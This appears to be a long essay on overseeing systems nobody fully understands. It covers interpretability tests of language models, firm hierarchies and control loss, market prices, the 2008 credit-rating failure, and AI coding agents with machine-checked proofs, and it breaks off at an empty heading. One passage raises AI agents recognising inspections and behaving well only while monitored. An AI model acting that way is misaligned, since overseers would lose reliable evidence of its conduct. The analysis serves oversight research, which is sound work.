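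A typical experiment uses short stories about two people. Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to someone. A language model should complete the story with "Juana". One simple procedure is to note whether the giver was named first or second and answer with the other person. To test whether a model works this way, researchers run it on a second story in which the giver is named first. They copy the part of the model's internal state that supposedly records this fact into the run about Juana and Kristi. If the model follows the procedure, its answer should change to "Kristi". The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

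In its strictest form, the test requires a separate group of artificial neurons for each variable in the procedure. Networks rarely meet this requirement, because they spread information across many neurons. Researchers therefore use a mathematical function, the alignment map, to rearrange the numbers before the swap, and then reverse the rearrangement afterwards. The map is usually a rotation, which mixes the numbers in a simple way.

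*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network passes the test for any procedure, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that the network solves the task, that it is large enough to fit the procedure, and that no layer loses information about the input. The last assumption suggests why the result holds. If the input can still be recovered from the internal state, a powerful enough map can work out the right answer itself and choose a state that makes the network produce it.

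Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the stories, a complicated map scored 100% with untrained language models that had random settings. It also matched trained models too small to have learned the task, though less accurately. One larger model began to get the stories right only after about 3,000 steps of training, but the most complicated map scored almost perfectly at every stage. The score of a simple map rose roughly as the model learned.

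This last result suggests that simple maps reveal more about the model. Sutter and colleagues were inclined towards that conclusion but said they could not justify it formally. Some networks seem to store information in complicated ways, and a researcher who allows only simple maps will miss that information.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and keep the definition, but reply that a system can carry out a procedure without being well explained by it. They count even a contrived mapping as enough to show that the system carries out the procedure, because the mapping gives someone control over the system. A good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new cases or after further training.

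Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, so that two identical shapes go with two identical faces. If the child does this by comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too broad. They also cite evidence that variables researchers had located in language models with simple maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task.

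One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this reply. They trained a complicated map on stories with one set of names, and it scored low on stories with entirely different names. A description that works only for familiar names is a poor explanation by Geiger and colleagues' standard. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and in one of the experiments even the complicated map did no better than about 50%.

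Testing on new cases is good advice for overseers too, but the result depends on the choice of cases. The shortened flower rule would also have passed on new flowers if they all had spiky leaves. Even when a summary passes, someone who wants to drill down from it may not know where to find the underlying detail. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that when two models agree under corresponding interventions, their agreement may not show where each high-level variable sits in the lower-level system.

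Restricting the map to something simple does not fully prevent false matches either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports false matches with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The paper tested the rule that sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman a plural one, which no competent English model follows. A language model's internal state differs between the two kinds of sentence, and shifting that state in another, unrelated way makes the next verb plural. The map combined the difference between the sentences with this unrelated shift, so copying from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made a plural verb more likely, and the model appeared to follow the rule.

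Nobody would believe that result, so it does little harm. Their other case is more worrying because other researchers had thought it plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, and it might do so as schoolchildren do, by carrying a one. Sutter and colleagues looked for a "carry" variable inside it. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry because the units add up to more than nine, while 18 + 11 has none. If the model has such a variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. The map they trained made swaps of this kind work well.

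They then deleted the part of the internal state that the map had used. The model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random parts of the same size left it at 99.1% on average. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not add with that variable. Someone who had found the variable could change the model's answers by altering it, and correctly predict the effect. But if they monitored it to catch addition mistakes, they would probably be watching something the model hardly uses.

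## What firms and economies show about overseeing what nobody fully understands

Researchers can test a description of a language model by deleting part of the model and seeing what happens, but a company director can't test the monthly profit figure that way. The case for trusting summaries of firms and economies rests on experience, because people have long managed both without anyone fully understanding either. How far that experience supports relying on summaries to understand far more complex systems depends on what the summaries leave out, who understands the missing details, and what the person in charge can still do.

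### A firm in which the boss knows more

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model of the firm as a way to reduce how much people have to learn. Some problems at work are common, and many are rare. Learning to solve each kind takes time, so it would be wasteful to teach everyone everything. Answering other people's questions also takes time, so in the most efficient arrangement, workers learn to solve the common problems themselves and pass the rest to a smaller group that has learned some of the rarer ones. That group passes what it can't solve to the next group up. A worker who is stuck only needs to know whom to ask next, not who has the answer.

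Suppose 320 workers each meet one problem a day and together solve four out of five. The other 64 go to four managers, who each need half an hour per problem and so can handle 16 in an eight-hour day. The managers solve three-quarters of these, and the last 16 fill the day of the one person at the top.

The boss deals with 5% of the firm's problems. The boss never sees the other 304, but this doesn't harm the firm because the people who solved them understand them. In Garicano's model, the boss may not know how to solve the routine problems, because they never reach the top.

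*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys research that builds on this idea and reports that early empirical work supported many of its main implications. This is good evidence about how firms divide up knowledge but weaker evidence about oversight, because the model assumes that workers can tell when they have failed to solve a problem and that someone higher up is more likely to solve it.

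### When the subordinate knows more

Suppose AI agents replace the 320 workers and know more than anyone above them. A problem that defeats the agents will probably defeat the boss too, so there is little point in passing it up. An agent also won't pass up a problem it has got wrong without noticing. The boss would see fewer problems as the agents improved. If they solved 99% of problems, only about three a day would leave the bottom level. People at the top could still usefully make other decisions, such as which of two aims matters more or whether to take an irreversible step, but the agents would have to recognise those decisions and pass them up.

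Boards and ministers already oversee work they don't fully understand. Few airline directors could repair an engine, and a health minister may have no medical training. *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999) models a firm by starting with owners who have the final say over every decision but too little time to use it. They delegate to subordinates, who are also short of time and delegate further. Some of these people coordinate and others specialise, and a coordinator can outrank a specialist without knowing more about the specialist's subject.

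An overseer who doesn't fully understand the work can still set aims, hire and dismiss people, compare results with promises, and ask a second expert. For example, a health minister who can't judge a surgical operation can see that more patients die at one hospital than at similar ones, and can ask a surgeon from another city why.

Comparing results works only if they appear in time and the overseer can understand them. A company's board can look at profit, which is a rough but useful measure. An Econlib essay on the economist Gordon Tullock's account of bureaucracy points out that government offices have no such measure, so supervisors there fall back on things like seniority, popularity and flattery.

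A second opinion helps only if the second expert knows about as much as the first and has no special reason to agree. Such an expert is fairly easy to find among surgeons, because there are many of them, they trained in different places, and some would readily contradict a colleague. If AI agents knew more than any human expert, the second opinion would have to come from another AI, which might make the same mistakes.

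Boards and ministers show that people can usefully oversee experts who know more than they do. But most of these experts can explain a decision to an intelligent outsider in an afternoon, and they have human rivals who can check them.

### How much of an instruction survives

In Garicano's model, questions don't change on their way up. Real messages do, and Oliver Williamson built a model of the firm around this in 1967. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set it out and extend it. Williamson defined control as the fraction a of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If a is the same at every step, and nothing lost at one step comes back at a later one, a firm with n levels carries out this share of what the top intends:

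a<sup>n−1</sup>

The exponent is n − 1 because n levels have n − 1 links between them. Small losses add up quickly: if a is 0.9, a value chosen only for illustration, about 53% survives the six links between seven levels.

Part of the loss comes from garbling. Williamson cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. A drawing of an owl had become recognisably a cat after eighteen people copied it in turn. People in these chains were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important, so asking them would not have revealed the distortion.

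The rest of the loss comes from limited attention. When fully occupied executives take on another division, they must accept less detail about the ones they already oversee. Software that relays messages word for word could end garbling, but the executives would still have to read less about each part of a larger firm.

Williamson's losses occur even when everyone wants the same thing. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials also look after their own interests, and argued that they distort the information they pass up and down the hierarchy. These distortions often accumulate over many levels, so the people at the top may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

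Downs thought organisations need duplicate channels of information and ways around the middle levels. Both look wasteful, but without them the people at the top can't check how distorted the official reports are. Williamson's formula gives a rough idea of what such remedies could be worth in a firm with seven levels, assuming that reports lose as much on the way up as instructions do on the way down:

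| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| No checks | 53% survives |
| Audits at every link, each correcting half the errors made there | 74% survives |
| One audit at the bottom, correcting half of all errors | 77% survives |
| Every other level skipped | 73% survives |
| Two independent reports to the top | 78% chance that at least one is right |

The single audit at the bottom does slightly better than six audits along the way, but it requires much more of the auditor, who has to know what the people at the top originally wanted and recognise it in the finished work. An auditor at one link only has to compare what one manager asked for with what the next one did.

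Skipping levels helps only if the longer links work nearly as well as the short ones. If managers who deal directly with people two levels down get 81% of their intentions across, the total falls back to 53%.

When the person at the top receives two reports, one will be right and the other wrong on about half of all matters, and the formula gives no way to tell which is right. The disagreement at least shows which matters to check. If both reports draw on the same source, they will agree even when they are wrong, and the second adds nothing.

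All these checks also need people to run them, and somebody has to oversee those people. Downs proposed as a law that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another.

In *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, Evans (1984) simulated other remedies in hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels. Mentoring suited large organisations with low staff turnover, while a second, parallel hierarchy suited small ones and those with high turnover. Where one unit's work depended on another's, control had to be high throughout the organisation.

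Economists disagree about whether control loss limits firm size. Williamson thought it did, and a numerical version of his model shows how. Suppose each manager has ten direct subordinates and earns 50% more than each of them. A production worker costs 1 and, if fully controlled, brings in 2 after other expenses. With a = 0.9, profit peaks at five levels, falls at six, and becomes a loss at seven. With a = 0.95, the most profitable firm has eleven levels and ten billion production workers. The model therefore explains why a limit might exist, but locating it requires a good estimate of a. When Canbäck tested Williamson's account in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, no American firm had more than ten levels.

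Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argued that the limit on a firm's size depends on whether employees can tell when someone is monitoring them. In their model, the number of levels sets no limit if employees can't tell, but loss of control may set one if they can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the first half of this claim and say that later authors refuted it mathematically. Whoever is right, it is worth checking whether AI agents can tell when they are being monitored, because an agent that recognised an inspection could behave well only during it.

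Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated how control changes over time. The boss starts with perfect information, gives orders, and asks the subordinate for the information needed next time. A boss with slightly worse information asks slightly worse questions and so gets worse answers. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 decision periods, control stayed high for a while and then collapsed suddenly and permanently.

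This result depends heavily on one assumption. When the researchers first let the answers worsen in proportion to the questions, control never collapsed. They judged this unrealistic and made the answers worsen faster than the questions, and control then collapsed. They say the model doesn't prove anything, but it does describe a danger that Williamson's fixed percentage leaves out, that overseers can become too poorly informed to ask the questions that would reveal their ignorance.

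### Prices and the tin market

Nobody is in charge of a market as a whole. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how it can still use facts scattered among millions of people, such as which ship is half empty or which machine is idle.

Hayek's main example is tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for it, or one source of supply disappears. The price rises, so people who use tin economise, and some switch to substitutes. This makes the substitutes scarcer, so the people who use those economise too. Nearly all of them do the right thing without knowing, or needing to know, whether demand rose or supply fell. Hayek compared producers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. The market works as a whole, he wrote, "not because any of its members survey the whole field" but because their limited views overlap.

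A price is an extreme abstraction that replaces a great many facts about mines, ships and factories with a single number. Hayek's tin example is strong evidence that people can coordinate through such abstractions without understanding the system. A manufacturer who uses less tin because its price has risen can't explain the shortage, say how long it will last or predict what an export ban would do.

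Hayek's tin example is much weaker evidence that people can oversee the system. The manufacturer is adjusting to the tin market, and nobody in the example is supervising that market. Hayek saw this as a strength. He thought the problem was "how to dispense with the need of conscious control", and he wrote the essay against people who wanted more of it, in response to the economist Oskar Lange, who defended a form of market socialism.

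Part of Hayek's argument counts against layered oversight. A central authority would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place, quality and other details. A particular decision may depend on exactly those details. Hayek concluded that a planner must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

He also warned against taking comfort from steady totals. Economic aggregates are much more stable than the detail beneath them. He thought this was because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver, and not because random changes cancel out. A minister who sees the same total every month doesn't see this work. If AI agents took it over, the total might stay the same for years, and the minister could learn little from it about how the agents would behave in a crisis.

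Governments oversee economies to some extent. They notice recessions and bank failures and respond with taxes, interest rates and laws. To respond well, they must foresee a policy's effects, which is harder than reading prices. Lucas's criticism of the models they used shows how easily they can get this wrong.

People also can't tell from prices whether an economy serves them well. Prices direct tin to whoever will pay most for it. If AI-run firms did most of the buying, tin could go to purposes that benefited no one while prices looked normal. If an AI planner could gather all the scattered knowledge that Hayek thought no central board could have, it would understand the economy, but the people relying on it might understand no more than before.

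### A summary that few people checked

Credit ratings are meant to help people judge risks they can't examine themselves. A rating is a few letters showing how likely a debt is to be repaid, with AAA as the safest grade. Before 2008, agencies gave that grade to a great many securities built from American home loans, and many buyers did no further checking.

Several layers lay between the credit ratings and the loans. Banks pooled mortgages and sold claims on the repayments in slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche were paid first, and those in the bottom one took the first losses. The lower tranches became hard to sell, so bankers bought them up and repackaged them as new securities, called collateralised debt obligations or CDOs, with tranches of their own. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, the tranches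 that went into CDOs were largely rated BBB or A, yet the rating agencies gave AAA ratings to a large share of the tranches CDOs issued.

This could make sense if the tranches failed independently. Suppose a new security is built from 100 tranches, each with a 5% chance of failing, and loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. The chance of a loss is about one in 50 million if the failures are independent, but one in 20 if all 100 tranches depend on national house prices and fail together. A buyer can't tell from a AAA rating which of these is closer to the truth. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that officials "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated."

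The rating agencies corrected their ratings abruptly in July 2007, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. On July 10, Standard & Poor's announced that it was reviewing its ratings of 612 securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers. The securities had an original value of $7.35 billion. The same day, Moody's downgraded 399 such securities, with an original value of $5.2 billion. Two days later, Standard & Poor's downgraded 498 of the 612 it was reviewing. By the end of the month, it had downgraded more than 1,000 mortgage securities and almost 100 CDO securities. The two agencies later cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings in these markets to junk.

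Bank leaders had paid little attention to what the ratings covered. Citigroup's chief executive told the inquiry commission that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". The commission found that senior managers at the insurer AIG didn't know the terms and risks of the company's huge exposure to such securities. It wrote that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the rating agencies.

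Some people understood what the letter ratings left out. The Senate report says that analysts inside both agencies knew about careless lending and poor-quality loans in the years before the crisis. At least one large investor acted on what it knew. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how the investment firm PIMCO stopped taking on new CDO deals. A PIMCO managing director said publicly that the agencies' methods weren't strict enough, particularly for new kinds of loans with almost no track record.

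Competing credit ratings offered little protection because the agencies that issued them had too much in common. Three agencies issued about 98% of all ratings, by some accounts, and accurate ratings of risky securities would have reduced their income. The law made matters worse by requiring some banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, which created pressure for inflated ratings. It also barred the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), from examining the substance of the agencies' models.

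HousingWire reported that when the SEC did look at how the agencies worked, in 2008, it found that none had comprehensive written procedures for rating these securities. Risk.net's *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* adds that staffing at two agencies hadn't kept up with the volume of deals. It also quotes an email from a manager in one agency's CDO group, who hoped they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters."

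None of this shows that the securities were beyond human understanding. The inquiry commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable, that there had been many warning signs, and that regulators had powers they chose not to use. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, Raiter (2010), who had run Standard & Poor's mortgage ratings until 2005, put the lack of SEC oversight first among the causes of the rating agencies' failure. Investors who looked behind the letter ratings could have found reasons for doubt, but few had much incentive to look while the securities were paying.

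Poor understanding was still part of the problem. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that officials lacked a clear grasp of the system they oversaw, partly because they could not see important markets. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what risks Lehman's derivatives contracts created for others. By then, officials needed to know how the hidden parts of the system connected but had very little time to learn.

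### What human oversight relies on

People do oversee firms, and to a lesser degree economies, through summaries of things they don't understand. When this works, it is partly because of conditions that an organisation chart doesn't show. An AI-run firm could copy a human firm's chart box for box and still lack all of them:

- There are people at every level. Any of them can notice that something looks wrong and object, warn an outsider or resign. The rating analysts show that noticing isn't enough, but a firm in which nobody notices has even less chance of correcting itself.
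- They share concepts. A surgeon and a minister mean much the same thing by a death, a risk or a reasonable precaution, so the surgeon can explain a problem without first teaching the minister medicine.
- They are liable for what they do. Managers can lose their jobs, and courts can fine companies or send people to prison. This gives people a reason to check work they would otherwise wave through, though it did too little at the rating agencies.
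- Change is slow enough to follow. An annual audit is useful because most of the firm it describes still exists when the auditor finishes. Mortgage finance changed faster than its supervisors' understanding of it.
- Outsiders can check. Auditors, courts, journalists and competitors can find things out without relying on the firm's own summary, and some of them benefit from proving it wrong. They need access to the detail and enough knowledge to make sense of it.

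## Layers in software, and whether AI coding agents are the next one

Many layers of software already operate without people. When a programmer writes a line of Python, other programs turn it into processor instructions, and there is no colleague at that level to notice a mistake, object or resign. Programmers have relied on such layers for decades, so codebases are the best evidence about layered oversight when machines do the lower-level work. Instead of people, programmers rely largely on contracts, which are exact statements of what a part will do.

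### Modules that hide a decision

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed a rule for dividing a program into parts, or modules. Each module should hide one design decision that might change, so that the rest of the program does not depend on it. Programmers call this *information hiding*.

Parnas compared two designs for a small program that makes an index of titles. The program lists each title several times, moving the first word to the end each time, so "History of Tin" also appears as "of Tin History" and "Tin History of". It then sorts all the lines alphabetically.

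The first design follows the order of the work. One module reads the titles into memory, another makes the shifted versions, another sorts them and another prints them. All of them depend on how the titles are stored. In the second design, one module stores the lines, and the others can get text only by requesting it from that module, for example by asking for the second character of the third word of line 12. Packing the characters more tightly to save memory would require changes to every module in the first design, but only to the storage module in the second, because the other modules could make the same requests and get the same answers.

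Either design could be charted as a handful of boxes, but the second is easier to oversee because less passes between its modules. A person can skip the inside of the storage module as long as it returns correct results. Information hiding is a way of building near-decomposable systems on purpose. It works only if the designers guess correctly which decisions will change. For example, if titles began to arrive in a script without spaces between words, a request for the third word would make no sense, and every module that used such requests would need to change.

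### What a compiler guarantees

A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a processor can run. It guarantees that the output means the same thing as the source under the rules of the language. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, calls this semantic preservation and counts any unintended change of meaning as a compiler bug.

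The guarantee leaves the compiler a lot of freedom. If the source code adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, the compiler may work out the answer in advance and produce a program that just outputs 5,050. A programmer who reads the source and predicts 5,050 will be right, even though the finished program does no adding.

Source code faithfully describes the program that runs, because the language's rules let a programmer predict the effect of any change to the source. Few summaries of firms or economies are nearly as faithful.

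Even this guarantee covers only what the language can express. Code that checks passwords should take the same time whatever the password, because attackers can otherwise learn something about it from the delays. Most languages give programmers no way to specify this, as Trail of Bits notes, so a compiler can make the timing depend on the password without breaking the guarantee. Joel Spolsky's law that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree applies to compilers too.

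### The case for calling prompts the next layer

AI coding agents take a request in ordinary language, write the code and often test it. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, argues that agents may be repeating what compilers did. When he began programming, some experienced colleagues still checked the assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, that their compilers produced. Over time they came to trust the compilers and stopped checking. Most programmers today never learn assembly, and Dash expects that most future programmers won't learn today's programming languages either. Rizvi-Martel (2026), in *Agentic Coding*, also compares mistrust of agents with mistrust of earlier layers.

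In Dash's account, people write specifications, give the system enough context, pay for several versions of the code in case some fail, and enforce tests. Some of those tests need a named person who is accountable for the result. Few people would then inspect the agents' code, just as few inspect compiled code now.

The history of software shows that people can stop reading a lower layer without disaster. But programmers stopped reading assembly after compilers had proved reliable at a task with a definite right answer. Whether coding agents can earn the same trust depends on whether their task also has a definite right answer.

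### The case against

Hans (2026), in *Understanding how software works*, answers the objection that he doesn't understand the layers beneath his own code either. He says he rarely needs to, for two reasons. First, the layers have specifications, so he can reason about his program without looking underneath. Second, each step from his code to the machine is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), so he or someone he pays can trace a fault down through the layers. Once a developer fixes a compiler bug, it usually stays fixed.

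Hans argues that prompts have neither property. No specification defines how a request becomes code, although the language of the generated code has one. If the result is disappointing, the programmer can't point to a rule the model broke.

Trail of Bits makes a similar argument and tests it on a short C program that adds one to a number. Three leading models of late 2025 produced the same Python translation, which appears perfect but can behave differently from the original. Whole numbers in C have a maximum, usually 2,147,483,647, and C leaves undefined what happens when a program adds one to that maximum. The C program might crash or jump to a large negative number, while the Python version gives 2,147,483,648.

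This example is weaker than it first appears. Since C allows anything to happen past the maximum, the Python version breaks no rule of C. It causes trouble only if the original programmer had checked what their compiler did and written other code that relied on it. Trail of Bits raises this possibility and concludes that no model could translate the code exactly without knowing what the programmer intended. A person would have the same difficulty, and a better model could at most notice the ambiguity and ask.

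### Randomness or the missing specification

Hans and Trail of Bits both object that agents' output varies and that nobody has specified exactly what it should be. These are separate problems, and the missing specification is the more serious one.

Compilers show that variation can be harmless. Two C compilers usually produce different machine code from the same source, and so do two versions of one compiler. Programmers seldom care, because all of the results have to mean the same thing. Some sorting programs make random choices as they run and still return a sorted list every time. Hans makes a similar point about programs that do several things at once. Their timing varies from run to run, which makes faults much harder to find, but contracts usually keep the programs understandable.

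Even if an agent had no randomness, a vague prompt would still not specify what the code should do. If a model always wrote the same code when asked to "fix the authentication bug", the user would get the same interpretation every time, but would have no more reason to think it was the intended one. The three models that translated the C program agreed completely, but nobody could tell from their agreement what the program's author wanted.

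Randomness matters more when the check on the output is incomplete. Suppose an agent keeps trying until a program passes the tests, and the tests let through 5% of wrong programs. If nine attempts in ten are right, about 0.6% of the accepted programs will be wrong. If only one in ten is right, the figure is 31%, because many more wrong programs reach the tests. With a perfect check, both figures would be zero, and a worse agent would only take longer.

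Complete checks are hard to write even for simple tasks. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends testing general properties on thousands of random inputs instead of a few examples, since a developer and a model may both miss the same unusual case. Its sample test for a sorting program checks that no item in the result is larger than the next one. A program that always returned an empty list would pass, so the test also has to check that the result contains the same items as the original list.

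*The Specification Spectrum* also points out that ordinary programming has never had complete specifications. Programmers routinely use other people's libraries after reading only a short introduction and a few function descriptions, and an update can break assumptions that nobody wrote down. This weakens the contrast Hans draws, since many of the layers programmers already rely on are only partly specified. But a popular library has thousands of users who run the same code and report its faults, as Linux users do, while code an agent has just written for one company has no such history.

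Randomness does make one lasting difference. A programmer can delete a compiled program and restore it by compiling the source again, but someone who deletes generated code and keeps only the prompt may get a different program from it, with different behaviour wherever the prompt was vague. The generated code therefore remains the only exact record of what the system does, even if nobody reads it.

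### How practice has moved

Companies are already using AI coding agents while this dispute continues. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the filing.

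Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the previous quarter as in 2024. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but either increase is too large for the old way of reviewing. If carefully reading a day's code took an hour in 2024, it would take eight hours by the lower figure and nearly 48 hours by the higher one.

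Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool, used to advise people to review every generated line. He now thinks every change needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it, but that person need not read all of it. He thinks how quickly a team can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. By that standard, a team could stop reading the code for a web page's layout long before it could stop reading the code that moves customers' money.

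Automated review is part of the replacement. Claude reviews nearly every change at Anthropic, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. But a low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review would have caught about a third of them. Earlier checks had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is an improvement, but the rest would still have reached users.

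Osmani also describes a 2013 Microsoft study in which developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects. When the researchers classified 570 review comments, only 14% were about defects. In the others, reviewers taught one another, shared background, suggested better approaches and maintained the team's norms, and a machine could catch every defect without doing most of this work.

### What disappears when nobody holds the design in mind

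In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main thing programmers produce is their own understanding of the program, which he called its theory. He considered the code and documents secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part, and see how to fit in a change.

In one of Naur's examples, the group that wrote a compiler gave a second group the full code, the documentation and personal advice to help it extend the compiler. In several important cases, the second group proposed patches that made no use of what the design already provided and would have spoiled its simplicity. The first group saw the problem at once and could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the first group's guidance, the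 original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He also thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a few cases. He was also writing about people, who could not read an entire codebase in minutes. But code records what its programmers chose, and usually leaves out the alternatives they rejected and why.

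The Trail of Bits engineer saw this happen with Vendetect, their own tool for detecting copied code. Another developer asked Claude for help when the tool crashed. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a computer's memory, and rewrote the function. The crash stopped, but Vendetect now found no copied code and failed its own tests. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's Mac treated as the same name.

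The engineer knew that the kind of data the function received kept it from ever calling itself more than a few times. Claude either missed that limit or did not rely on it. But the engineer had not looked at the function for months and at first found Claude's diagnosis plausible. Newer agents may be better at running the existing tests before they submit a change. Tests can show that a repair has broken something, but somebody still has to know enough to find the right repair.

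Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, looks at the same problem from the perspective of people who work with agents every day. He accepts that agents are getting better at checking their own work, but argues that people should understand it for a different reason, so that they can take part in the project. A project involves many rounds of work, and people who don't understand the current system can't come up with good ideas for the next round. Litt relates this to "cognitive debt", an idea the researcher Margaret Storey helped popularise, which Willison (2026) describes as a person's understanding drifting away from how the code works.

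Litt borrows his remedies from teaching. He has an agent write an explanation of each change, starting with the background and the goal and followed by a five-question quiz. He won't send code to anyone until he can pass the quiz. When an agent migrated his website to a framework he didn't know, he could only say that the result seemed about right. He then had the agent build a kind of game in which he migrated the site himself, step by step, with the old and new versions side by side. He reports that this taught him about as much as doing the job by hand and took much less time. These are one designer's experiences, but the quiz tests comprehension directly, while most review processes record only that someone approved the change.

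People may also keep the theory at a higher level and give it up at the lower one. Willison quotes the designer Matt Webb, who says he looks at lines of code less than ever and thinks about architecture more. Parnas's modules would suit this well if people settled the interfaces and agents wrote the code behind them. However, the SlopCodeBench benchmark and Meng and Jackson's proposed program structure were both motivated by doubts about how coherent agents' code is.

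In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes losing some of his coding ability after a period of delegating to agents. Despite more than ten years as a programmer, he could not write the solution to a coding test he took for fun, although he could have explained it to someone else. A programmer in that position can still design a system and perhaps predict what it will do, but will struggle to work through the underlying code when the agent's explanation is wrong.

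### Contracts that a machine has checked

For some software, people can rely on a layer without reading it and without trusting whoever wrote it, because a machine has checked a proof that it meets its contract. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is the best-known example. Its central theorem says roughly this, for every source program S that avoids undefined operations:

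if CompCert translates S into C, then anything C does is something S allows

The proof covers every such program anyone could write, which no set of tests could do. In 2011 Yang, Chen and colleagues reported that they had found more than 325 bugs by feeding random programs to many C compilers. The few they found in CompCert were all in parts that the proof did not then cover. After about six years of computing time, they had found no case where the proved part produced wrong code.

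Agents can now write proofs as well as programs, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows what people can do with such a proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition on a long list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, said that every method needs at least about 2<sup>cn</sup> steps, for some fixed number c above zero. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed this or something stronger.

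In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate refutations found by their models. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core method with no human input. The site hosting the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Both companies also supplied computer-checkable proofs in Lean.

OpenAI's method, leaving out smaller terms, takes about 2<sup>fn</sup> steps, where f is a constant times

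log log n ÷ √(log n)

As n grows, f eventually falls below any fixed c, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. It falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1 for illustration:

| Number of switches, n | f |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536) | 1 |
| 2<sup>64</sup> | 0.75 |
| 2<sup>256</sup> (a 78-digit number) | 0.5 |
| 2<sup>65,536</sup> | 0.06 |

People could build on the result without first understanding the original papers. Two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs. Both had aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest method, and Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026)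 quotes them as saying that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore approaches.

In this case, a correct but difficult result came first and readable descriptions came later. The later authors knew that an answer existed and roughly what it looked like, and they could give up some speed to make it clearer. Not every result will be explained so quickly. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the proof the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper, and Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can use the theorem now, but it may take them years to extract the ideas.

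### What people still have to understand

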